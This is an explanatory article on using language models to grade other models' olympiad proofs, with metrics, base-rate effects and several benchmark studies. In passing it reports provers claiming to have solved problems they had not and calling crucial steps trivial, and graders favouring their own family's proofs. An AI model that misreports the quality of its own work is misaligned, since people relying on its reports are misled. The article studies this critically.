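# Strong language models as graders of other models' reasoning, and how long they can do the job

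## What it means for one model to grade another's reasoning

Model grading is the use of one large language model to assess reasoning that another has written. Most of the careful work on it concerns mathematical proofs, because experts can usually settle whether a proof is correct, which gives researchers a standard to measure the model against. Experts are slow and expensive, though. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited thirteen judges, all of whom had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or come close to qualifying, to label 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Only about a tenth of the proofs got a second reader. Expert verdicts like these are called the *ground truth*. A language model that takes over the judges' job is a *grader* (also called a judge or verifier), and the model that wrote the proof is the *prover*. A small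 trusted program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs are still written in ordinary prose.

The early experiments relied on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI introduced this type of model with o1 in 2024 and developed it further in o3, released in April 2025. In much of the training, the model attempts problems with known answers, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches, without checking the steps in between. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, credit this method with much of the progress on competition problems that have short answers. Newer models are much stronger than o1 and o3. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*,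 report that a Google system earned 65.7% of the points on hard olympiad proofs, compared with 20.5% for o3. By 2026 frontier models were settling open problems, according to Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*

### Four tasks that go by one name

"Grading" can mean at least four things, and a model that is nearly perfect at one may be mediocre at another.

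In the easiest kind of grading, the grader finds the final answer in the prover's solution and decides whether it agrees with the known one. This takes some flexibility, since "all real numbers except −4" and a union of two open intervals can be the same answer, but the grader does not judge the argument. Luong and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on this task, and it graded 9 of 800 solutions incorrectly.

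To pass or fail a proof, the grader has to read the argument itself. Real proofs leave things out, so graders also need a convention for how much a correct proof may omit. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote guidelines on this for their judges and revised them after a pilot round.

Olympiad graders give a score from 0 to 7. On the simplified scale that Luong and colleagues use, 7 means complete and rigorous, 6 means almost correct with minor errors, 1 means mostly wrong with some relevant result, and 0 means worthless. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, prefer the full scale because a verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't separate a nearly correct proof from a worthless one, which matters when someone has to pick the best of sixteen imperfect attempts. Grading on a scale is also harder than giving a verdict. Luong and colleagues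 had five models sort 1,000 proofs into four bands of their scale, with about the same number of proofs in each band. The most accurate model, o3, scored 54.0%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

Turning a score into a verdict requires a pass mark, which differs between papers. Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as correct in their main results, while Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, passes any score of 6 or higher. Both use the proofs that Luong and colleagues released, so a proof with a human score of 6 is treated as flawed in the first paper but sound in the second.

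The remaining task is to find the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the grader a solution split into numbered steps, and the grader must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The test covers only the first error because the steps after it can't be clearly labelled right or wrong. If a step gets x = 2 when x should be 3, the later algebra may be valid and still not lead to the correct answer. The test dates from December 2024, and researchers still use it, for instance in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

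A grader can give a correct "fail" verdict without finding an error. When Naik and colleagues used one strict prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. But the researchers couldn't tell from the verdicts alone whether the models had seen the errors or were rejecting most of what they read. To find out, they needed a list of the actual errors. They had GPT-5 Mini compile one with 140 entries and checked 15 of them themselves.

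The materials a grader is given matter as much as the task. For a competition problem, researchers can supply a *reference solution*, which is a proof known to be correct, and sometimes a marking scheme that lists what earns and loses points. In tests by Ma and colleagues, o3's scores were off by an average of 0.96 points with both and 1.68 with neither. Naik and colleagues give their graders no reference solution and find that small open models trail frontier models by up to about 10% in accuracy. Grayzel supplies one and finds no measurable gap between the best cheap models and the frontier. The comparison is loose because the two studies also differ in their models and pass marks, but Grayzel's explanation, that a reference solution leaves the grader less to work out, is plausible. Reference solutions exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, and Grayzel does not claim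 that the result holds without one.

### Why a right answer says little about the reasoning

Answer matching is very accurate and takes little compute, but it can't replace the harder tasks because a prover can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It can test a few small cases and assume the pattern holds, or it can guess. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line gives x = 73, which is correct. In another case, the required answer was a sum m + n, and the wrong pair of numbers matched the key because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29.

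Zheng and colleagues measured how common this is. They took solutions whose final answers were right and had experts with doctoral-level training look for faulty steps:

| Source of the problems | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024, which are weak by present standards, so the levels are out of date, but the rise with difficulty is still useful. OpenAI's early reasoning models had the same weakness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 problems from IMO shortlists, in which only 12.5% of o1's right answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a fully correct solution. In 2025, o3 did better, but its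 answers were still right much more often than its proofs.

There is some evidence that the gap is closing. *Stress-Testing* finds that, on its own problems, the gap is smallest for the largest and best models. But *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examines 105 chains of reasoning that an automatic procedure had certified, on questions from the science test GPQA. In 25 of them, the answer matched the key but a model auditor rejected the argument. No human checked those rejections, and the auditor saw only an abridged version of each argument, so some of the 25 may be sound.

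### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader that gives verdicts can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a flawed proof (a *false pass*) or reject a sound one (a *false fail*).

The literature has no agreed names for these errors, and papers use the usual statistical terms in opposite senses. Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative. Grayzel calls it a false positive, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same term for accepted wrong answers. They differ on whether "positive" means that the proof is good or that the grader has detected an error, and a reader who misses this will get findings backwards. When Naik and colleagues report that small models have false negative rates 13.3 points above those of frontier models, they mean that small models accept flawed proofs more often.

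Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the experts', is misleading when sound and flawed proofs are unevenly represented. In Grayzel's validation sample of 200 proofs, 71.5% were flawed, so a program that rejects every proof without reading it is right 71.5% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The program that rejects everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7% for their graders.

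*Kappa* corrects for chance differently. It compares the observed agreement between two graders with the agreement they would reach by handing out verdicts at random, each at its own usual pass rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The fail-everything program scores exactly 0. Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with the humans on 85.5% of the same sample, scores 0.68. For grades on the 0–7 scale, a quadratic weighted form weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7 against a 0 counts forty-nine times as much as a 7 against a 6.

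Papers also often report *precision*, the share of accepted proofs that are sound, and *recall*, the share of sound proofs that are accepted. F1 usually combines these two, as it does in Grayzel's paper, but on ProcessBench it combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so F1 scores from the two settings are not comparable. For 0–7 scores, papers give the average error in points or a correlation with the human scores. Correlations can make a grader look more accurate than it is. Luong and colleagues report correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between their automatic grader and human experts, but these compare each prover's average over 30 problems. Averaging hides mistakes on single proofs, so a grader can rank provers well and still be unreliable on individual proofs.

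These numbers are no more reliable than the human verdicts they are based on. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If the judges made mistakes independently, each was wrong on about 5% of proofs, so even a perfect grader would match a single judge only about 95% of the time.

A grader can also reach decent accuracy using features unrelated to mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the same collection that fails a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", passes any other proof whose text contains a row of three dashes, and fails the rest. It was right 65% of the time and beat GPT-4.1. The models in the collection were bad at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with dashes.

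### The same grader on easier and harder problems

Suppose a grader errs on 15% of sound proofs and 15% of flawed ones. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 85%, whatever share of the proofs is sound. If 30 of 100 proofs are sound, the grader accepts on average 25.5 of the sound proofs and 10.5 of the 70 flawed ones, so about 29% of the 36 proofs it accepts are flawed.

If the problems are instead near the limit of what the prover can do, and only 5 proofs in 100 are sound, the grader accepts on average 4.25 of those and 14.25 of the 95 flawed ones. About 77% of the proofs it accepts are now flawed, though the grader has not changed.

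| Sound proofs per 100 | Passes | Share of passes that are flawed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 15% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 36 | 29% | 0.66 |
| 15 | 25.5 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 77% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 95% | 0.08 |

So the grader becomes less useful as the problems get harder for the prover, which is usually when someone most wants a grader. When only 5 proofs in 100 are sound, 77% of the proofs it passes are flawed. To reduce that to 29%, it would have to pass under 2% of flawed proofs instead of 15%. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if hard problems were no harder to grade. When most proofs are sound, the grader's rejections become less useful instead. If 95 proofs in 100 are sound, about 77% of the proofs it fails are sound.

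Real graders perform much like this hypothetical one. In Grayzel's study, about a third of the full set of 1,000 proofs were sound. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 18% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 11% of the sound ones, so 28% of the proofs it accepted were flawed.

In an extreme case, Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 attempts by GPT-OSS, a much weaker prover, at two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, problems 5 and 6. All 48 attempts had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. It therefore graded 41 of 48 correctly, about 85%, even though every attempt it accepted was wrong. Showing GPT-5 a correct solution did not fix this, and neither did taking a majority vote over five separate gradings.

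## o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 as graders of olympiad proofs in 2025

In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, published two tests of model graders that seemed to contradict each other. In one, o3-mini gave nearly half marks to proofs that human judges considered almost worthless. In the other, several models agreed with human judges almost as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Different standards can't explain this, because all five people who wrote the later paper had also worked on the earlier one. Since o4-mini graded proofs in both tests, its results can help show how much of the disagreement comes from the graders and how much from the proofs.

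### Six problems from the 2025 USA olympiad

In the earlier test, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), eleven models each wrote four solutions to every one of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), 264 in all. Four human judges graded the solutions on the 0–7 scale, two judges to a problem. The olympiad doesn't publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own, using solutions from online forums that they had checked. For example, the scheme for Problem 1, a proof about the digits of a power of n in base 2n, gives 1 point for a formula giving each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for finishing the argument.

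The best of the eleven provers, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven averaged 2 points or less. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions got full marks. But the provers almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, and o3-mini in particular often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. A grader therefore had to find the gaps in proofs that looked complete.

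Petrov and colleagues then had o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the same solutions. Each prompt contained the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example grading. The table shows average totals out of 42, and the bottom row is the plain average of the rows above it.

| Prover | Human judges | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
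| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
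| Average | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the human judges gave 0.9, which is about 22 times as many. No other grader and prover in the table are as far apart in relative terms, but o3-mini wasn't especially kind to itself. It gave eight of the eleven provers between 18 and 22 points, and its highest total went to QwQ, a small open model that earned 1.2 from the humans. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for o3-mini to follow, and that Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking lost points for disorderly presentation.

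Across the eleven provers, o3-mini's totals correlate with the human totals at only about 0.18, and Claude 3.7's at about 0.29, although each total is based on 24 solutions. A grader that gave each proof 7 or 0 by coin toss would average 21, not far above o3-mini's 18.7.

o4-mini did much better, with a correlation of about 0.65. It gave the May version of DeepSeek-R1 12.0 points where the humans gave 12.6, and it gave Claude 3.7 2.0 where they gave 1.5. But it also gave o1-pro 12.8 points for proofs that earned 1.2 from the humans, which put o1-pro ahead of the prover that the humans ranked first.

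### Bias towards a model's own family

o1-pro is an OpenAI model, like o4-mini. Petrov and colleagues tested whether o4-mini favoured OpenAI's provers in general. They subtracted the human score from the model's score for each solution and compared the average difference for OpenAI's provers with the average for everyone else's. To see how large a gap could arise by luck, they shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" 10,000 times and recomputed it. They report that o4-mini gave OpenAI's proofs 41.3% more points, while Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more and o3-mini 3.7% fewer.

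These percentages are hard to interpret. The paper's appendix defines them as the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps, divided by the grader's average score. Taken literally, this measures how large a gap chance could produce, not the gap the researchers observed. It also couldn't be negative, because the shuffled gaps centre on zero, yet o3-mini's figure is negative.

The observed gaps can be calculated from the totals in the table. o4-mini overmarked the four OpenAI provers by about 8.5 points on average and the seven others by 2.8, a difference of 5.7 points, or 60% of the average score it gave. The same calculation gives 27% for Claude 3.7 and 10% for o3-mini, so even o3-mini overmarked OpenAI's proofs somewhat more than the others. The reported figures would make sense as the part of each gap that chance can't explain, but the paper doesn't describe them that way. Either way, o4-mini's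 bias is by far the largest.

It's less clear that o4-mini favoured OpenAI's proofs because they came from related models. The human judges noted that o3-mini and o1-pro wrote clear, well-organised solutions, while those from QwQ and Flash-Thinking were often close to unreadable. A grader that rewards tidy writing would overmark OpenAI's proofs no matter who had trained it. Claude 3.7, which OpenAI didn't train, showed a smaller bias in the same direction, which supports this explanation. But tidiness can't explain all of o4-mini's overmarking, because it overmarked QwQ by 5.9 points, more than any other prover from outside OpenAI.

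Broader work on model graders suggests that family bias is real. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for the quality of the text and finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still score their own outputs higher. GPT and Claude graders also tend to favour other models from their own family. However, weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own outputs, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines one possible cause, that text from a related model is more familiar to the grader. It records the probability the grader assigns to each answer and checks how much of the family preference this explains.

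### A larger and more balanced collection

Dekoninck and colleagues tested graders on 293 of the 5,062 proofs in their corpus. The graders judged each proof correct or incorrect instead of scoring it, and they had no reference solution or marking scheme. The problems came from many competitions, some much easier than the USAMO, because the researchers wanted the provers to succeed about half the time. Across the whole corpus, 43% of the proofs are correct.

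| Grader | Agreement with the human verdict, one reading | Majority of five readings |
|---|---|---|
| Second human judge | 90.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Baseline | 53.2% | 53.2% |

The baseline fails any proof shorter than 100 characters and guesses on the rest. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out a long chain of reasoning first, barely beats it. With 293 proofs, sampling error is about four points either way, so the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 could easily change on another sample. Running the test cost $93.30 with o3, but only $29.57 with o4-mini and $3.79 with Qwen3-235B.

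Taking the majority vote of five readings raised o3's accuracy only from 83.1% to 84.3%. If its mistakes had been independent between readings, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time, so o3 must have been making mostly the same mistakes on the same proofs each time.

Dekoninck and colleagues trained OPC-R1-8B, a small open model, on other proofs from the corpus, with the human verdicts as the reward. Before this training, its accuracy on a single reading was 70.7%. They warn that the trained model may do worse on proofs from elsewhere. This seems a serious possibility, since a crude rule about triangles and dashes gets 65% on the same collection.

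### How often the human judges were wrong

The estimate that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs comes from the 90.4% agreement between two judges. Dekoninck and colleagues suppose that every judge errs with the same probability p and that the errors are independent. Two judges then agree when both are right, with probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, with probability p². Two wrong judges always agree because there is only one wrong verdict to give. So

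0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which simplifies to

p² − p + 0.048 = 0

The solutions are about 0.051 and 0.949. The second would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong, which leaves the first.

The same reasoning corrects the graders' scores. Let a be the probability that a grader's verdict is really correct. The grader matches a human judge when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

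Solving for a gives

a = (measured agreement − p) / (1 − 2p)

For o3 this is (0.831 − 0.051) / 0.899, or about 87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority verdict rises from 88.1% to about 92%. These graders are more accurate than their raw scores suggest because the human was wrong in some of the disagreements. But a single human judge is also more accurate, at about 95% rather than 90.4%. o3 is therefore wrong on 13% of proofs, more than two and a half times a judge's 5%, and Gemini's majority verdict is wrong about one and a half times as often as a judge.

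All of this assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed the cases where two judges disagreed and found that in most of them, one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. If an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, another judge is more likely than average to miss it too, and then both agree on the wrong verdict. If judges do tend to miss the same errors, the true human error rate is above 5%.

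After several hundred proofs, the researchers also began showing the judges a summary by o4-mini that listed possible problems with each proof but gave no verdict. The same summary could mislead both judges in the same way, and o4-mini might then get credit as a grader for sharing their mistakes. The researchers checked whether o4-mini agreed with the judges more often after the summaries were introduced, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring about the summaries, but a model and a human can still miss the same error independently. When that happens, the raw score already gives the grader too much credit, and the correction gives it even more.

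### o3 on its own proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues also split the results by prover. Each row below shows one grader's accuracy on the proofs of four different provers.

| Grader | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by o4-mini | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 87.1% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| o4-mini | 86.9% | 81.3% | 83.1% | 84.1% |
| o3 | 85.9% | 84.8% | 76.9% | 87.8% |
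| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% | 81.9% | 79.1% | 84.4% |

o3 graded between 84.8% and 87.8% of the other models' proofs correctly, but only 76.9% of its own. Its proofs weren't unusually hard to grade, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.6% of them right. Gemini and o4-mini were also at their worst on their own proofs. Qwen3-235B was the exception and did best on its own.

The individual figures are imprecise. If the 293 proofs are spread about evenly over five provers, each cell covers roughly 60, and sampling error could move its figure by ten points in either direction. The overall pattern is a little stronger as evidence than any one cell. If a grader's lowest score were equally likely to fall on any of the four provers, at least three of the four graders would do worst on their own proofs only about 5% of the time.

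This is a different weakness from the favouritism in the USAMO experiment. A grader with a family bias gives related provers too many points, but the figures here count both overly generous and overly harsh grades, so we can't tell from them which way o3 erred on its own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. This is to be expected, because if o3 accepted a false step when writing a proof, it will probably accept it again when grading.

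o3 also wrote many proofs of the kind that would cause this problem. On competition questions with a final answer, its accuracy fell by almost 30% when the judges demanded a correct proof as well, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet some of o3's failures should have been easy to catch. The provers admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and 109 of those admissions came from o3.

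### Choosing the best of eight proofs

A grader that gives unreliable verdicts can still be useful for picking the most promising of several attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 152 hard olympiad problems and then choose one. For 60 of the problems, human judges checked all eight proofs, this time without seeing o4-mini's summaries.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

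- o4-mini gives each proof a verdict, and the program takes any proof that passes.
- o4-mini scores each proof from 0 to 7, and the program takes the highest score.
- The proofs meet in a knockout tournament. In each match, o4-mini reads two proofs and decides which is better.
- Every proof meets every other, and the program turns the results into ratings.

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. If proof i has rating r_i and proof j has rating r_j, then

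P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

A proof rated 1 point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. The program finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely and picks the proof with the highest rating.

A single attempt by o4-mini was correct 26% of the time. Choosing among several attempts by verdict or score raised this to 36%, and ranking them raised it to 47%. Verdicts and scores stopped helping after about five candidates, while ranking was still improving at eight. Comparing every pair beat a knockout by about 3 percentage points, or two of the 60 problems, but with eight candidates it takes 28 comparisons instead of seven.

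The paper doesn't explain why absolute grading levels off, but false passes are a likely reason. Suppose a grader passes 15% of flawed proofs and seven of the eight candidates are flawed. If the errors are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one flawed proof passes, and the grader's verdicts then don't distinguish it from a sound one. More candidates produce more false passes. Scores from 0 to 7 have the same problem when several proofs get the top mark. Comparing two proofs forces o4-mini to look for a difference between them, and general leniency cancels out because it benefits both.

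This gain is more notable because o4-mini was choosing among its own proofs, which it judged least accurately. But ranking only finds the best proof available. More than half of the proofs o4-mini selected were still wrong, and the ranking doesn't show which ones.

### Why the two tests disagree

Dekoninck and colleagues try to explain why their result seemed to contradict the earlier one. They point out that the USAMO experiment had few problems, used older models and asked for scores, which are harder to give than verdicts, and that they had put considerable effort into their own prompts. They didn't run an experiment to separate these explanations, but the published figures allow some rough checks.

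Older models can explain only part of the difference between the two tests. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were by far the worst graders in the earlier test and weren't used in the later one. But o4-mini graded in both. It doubled the average score in the USAMO experiment, yet got 83.8% of the verdicts right on the corpus.

The two collections contained very different mixes of good and bad proofs, and this fits o4-mini's results better than any explanation the researchers list. In the USAMO experiment, the human judges' points add up to the equivalent of about 29 complete solutions out of 264, or 11%. When nearly every proof deserves a score close to 0, a grader's mistakes will almost always be overmarking.

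The size of this effect can be estimated from the corpus, where o4-mini's verdict differed from the human one on about 16% of proofs. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on the USAMO solutions, and every solution is worth either 7 points or nothing, it accepts about 24 of the 29 sound solutions and 38 of the 235 flawed ones. Those 62 acceptances give the average prover 9.9 points out of 42, or 8.7 if the error rate is corrected for human mistakes. The average that o4-mini actually gave was 9.4.

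The comparison is rough, because real scores include partial credit, o4-mini's two kinds of mistake may not be equally common, and it had a marking scheme and a verified solution for the USAMO problems, which ought to have helped. Still, the two results for o4-mini are compatible, because a grader that is right about 84% of the time on a balanced collection will roughly double the scores on a collection that is almost all bad. To reach its average of 18.7 in the same way, o3-mini would have to be wrong on about 43% of the solutions. So o3-mini seems to have been a far weaker grader, whatever the mix of good and bad solutions.

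The change of scale may also make o3-mini look worse than it was. If a grader gives 3 points to every worthless proof, it awards 18 out of 42 over six problems, which makes it look unreliable. But Dekoninck and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it would earn at least 5 points, so by their standard the same grader correctly fails every worthless proof. The published totals can't show whether o3-mini gave middling scores to everything or full marks to almost half of the proofs. A marking scheme could encourage middling scores, because a flawed proof can earn separate points for having a formula, a bound and a conclusion in the right places. Petrov and colleagues did find that graders often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

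The prompts also differed in ways that could have affected the grades. For the corpus, the graders received essentially the same rules as the human judges, which were to fail a proof that calls a non-obvious step trivial, skips heavy algebra, generalises from a pattern without proof or cites a theorem that nobody can find. The USAMO prompt asked for careful reasoning and rigorous steps but left the rest to the marking scheme. Its one worked example paired a correct solution with its grading, and the sample printed in the paper gets all 7 points. A grader shown only a perfect score might lean towards high marks. Nobody tested this, though it would have been easy to add an example of a proof that earned 0.

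None of these differences explains the bias towards OpenAI. Humans rated o1-pro and Claude 3.7 about equally, but o4-mini gave o1-pro 11.6 points too many and Claude 3.7 only half a point too many. If the mix of proofs fully explained the bias, o4-mini should have overmarked all the weak provers by similar amounts.

### Whether this was near-human grading

Dekoninck and colleagues' description of the models as near-human judges is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with five readings, when it gives pass-or-fail verdicts on a balanced collection of proofs. The description is generous to o3, and it doesn't carry over to the conditions of the USAMO experiment, where roughly 11% of proofs were sound. With that share of sound proofs, if a human judge erred on 5% of proofs, about 30% of the ones they accepted would be flawed. With o3's corrected error rate of 13%, about 55% of the accepted proofs would be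 flawed.

The human judges saw official solutions when these existed, and later they also had o4-mini's summaries. The model graders saw only the problem and the proof, so 83.1% is a respectable result for o3. But the remaining errors would matter to anyone who wanted to replace the judges, and o3's were concentrated in proofs that o3 itself had written, where a lab would find them most inconvenient.

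Graders improved quickly after this. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from an overlapping team, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded solutions to the 2026 USAMO, and humans then reviewed every one. To reduce the influence of style, the researchers first had Gemini rewrite all the proofs in a standard format.

| Prover | After human review | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
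|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4's scores are almost identical to the reviewed ones, even for its own proofs, though nearly all of those were correct, which left little room for overmarking. Gemini and Claude overmarked their own proofs by 11 or 12 percentage points. Bias toward their own model families doesn't explain all of this, since Gemini overmarked Claude's proofs by 19 points, more than it overmarked its own.

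The human scores in this table aren't fully independent of the graders, because the reviewers read the models' explanations as they worked and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the models had already found every error. The older problems haven't become easy to grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on solutions to the 2025 USAMO with planted errors, and every model agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with each other.

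## Graders given a reference solution and a marking scheme

The graders in the USAMO experiment had a verified solution and a marking scheme, while those tested on the Open Proof Corpus had neither. The two tests differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much these materials help. Ma and colleagues measured their effect directly by having the same graders score the same proofs several times, changing only the materials provided.

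### ProofBench

ProofBench has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam, a contest for North American university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and five experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

*MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions, and human experts write the marking schemes that the organisers don't publish. Ma and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme from each problem and its reference solutions, listing what earns points, what loses them and what earns nothing. Experts considered about 85% of these schemes reasonable and high-quality.

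One of these schemes covers Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. A proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A proof that stops after the counting argument gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed final lemma gets at most 5. Checking specific examples or just stating theorems earns nothing.

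Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. The table shows how far their scores were from the experts' on average, in points.

| Grader | No materials | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
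| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Most of the improvement comes from the marking scheme. Five of the six graders did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference solution, although most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the materials, but their figures don't clearly support this. The marking scheme cut DeepSeek-R1's error by about 1.5 points. Once every grader had a scheme, the five reasoning models' errors were within 0.3 points of each other, and DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was more accurate than o3 without one. Only GPT-4o, which doesn't write out a long chain of reasoning first, was still much less accurate than the others.

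Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six graders gave too many points, from 0.9 on average for o3 to 2.6 for GPT-4o. On proofs that deserved between 0 and 2 points, o3 without these materials gave 1.7 too many on average, but on proofs that deserved 5 or more, it gave about 0.8 fewer than it did with both. Its scores therefore bunched in the middle, which suggests that it had trouble judging how close an incomplete proof was to a full solution.

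### ProofGrader and its mistakes

ProofGrader, the best combination Ma and colleagues found, consists of o3 with a reference solution, a marking scheme and an instruction to give equal credit for valid alternative approaches. o3 grades each proof five times, and the median is the final score. Its average error is 0.93 points, and 77.7% of its scores are within one point of the experts'. Two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues hope to use ProofGrader as a reward in training.

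Many of ProofGrader's larger mistakes come from how it applies the scheme. It gives points to proofs whose structure mirrors the scheme even when their central claims are false, and it often treats a fatal logical error as a small gap in the justification. It grades too harshly about as often as too leniently, for example by deducting points twice for one flaw.

The researchers also compared three single-reading graders on proofs by different provers. Each was least accurate on its own proofs, as on the Open Proof Corpus, but here the direction of the errors is also known. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high and DeepSeek-R1 marked its own 1.0 too high, while o3 marked its own 0.4 too low. So favouritism doesn't explain o3's lower accuracy on its own proofs, at least when it has a marking scheme.

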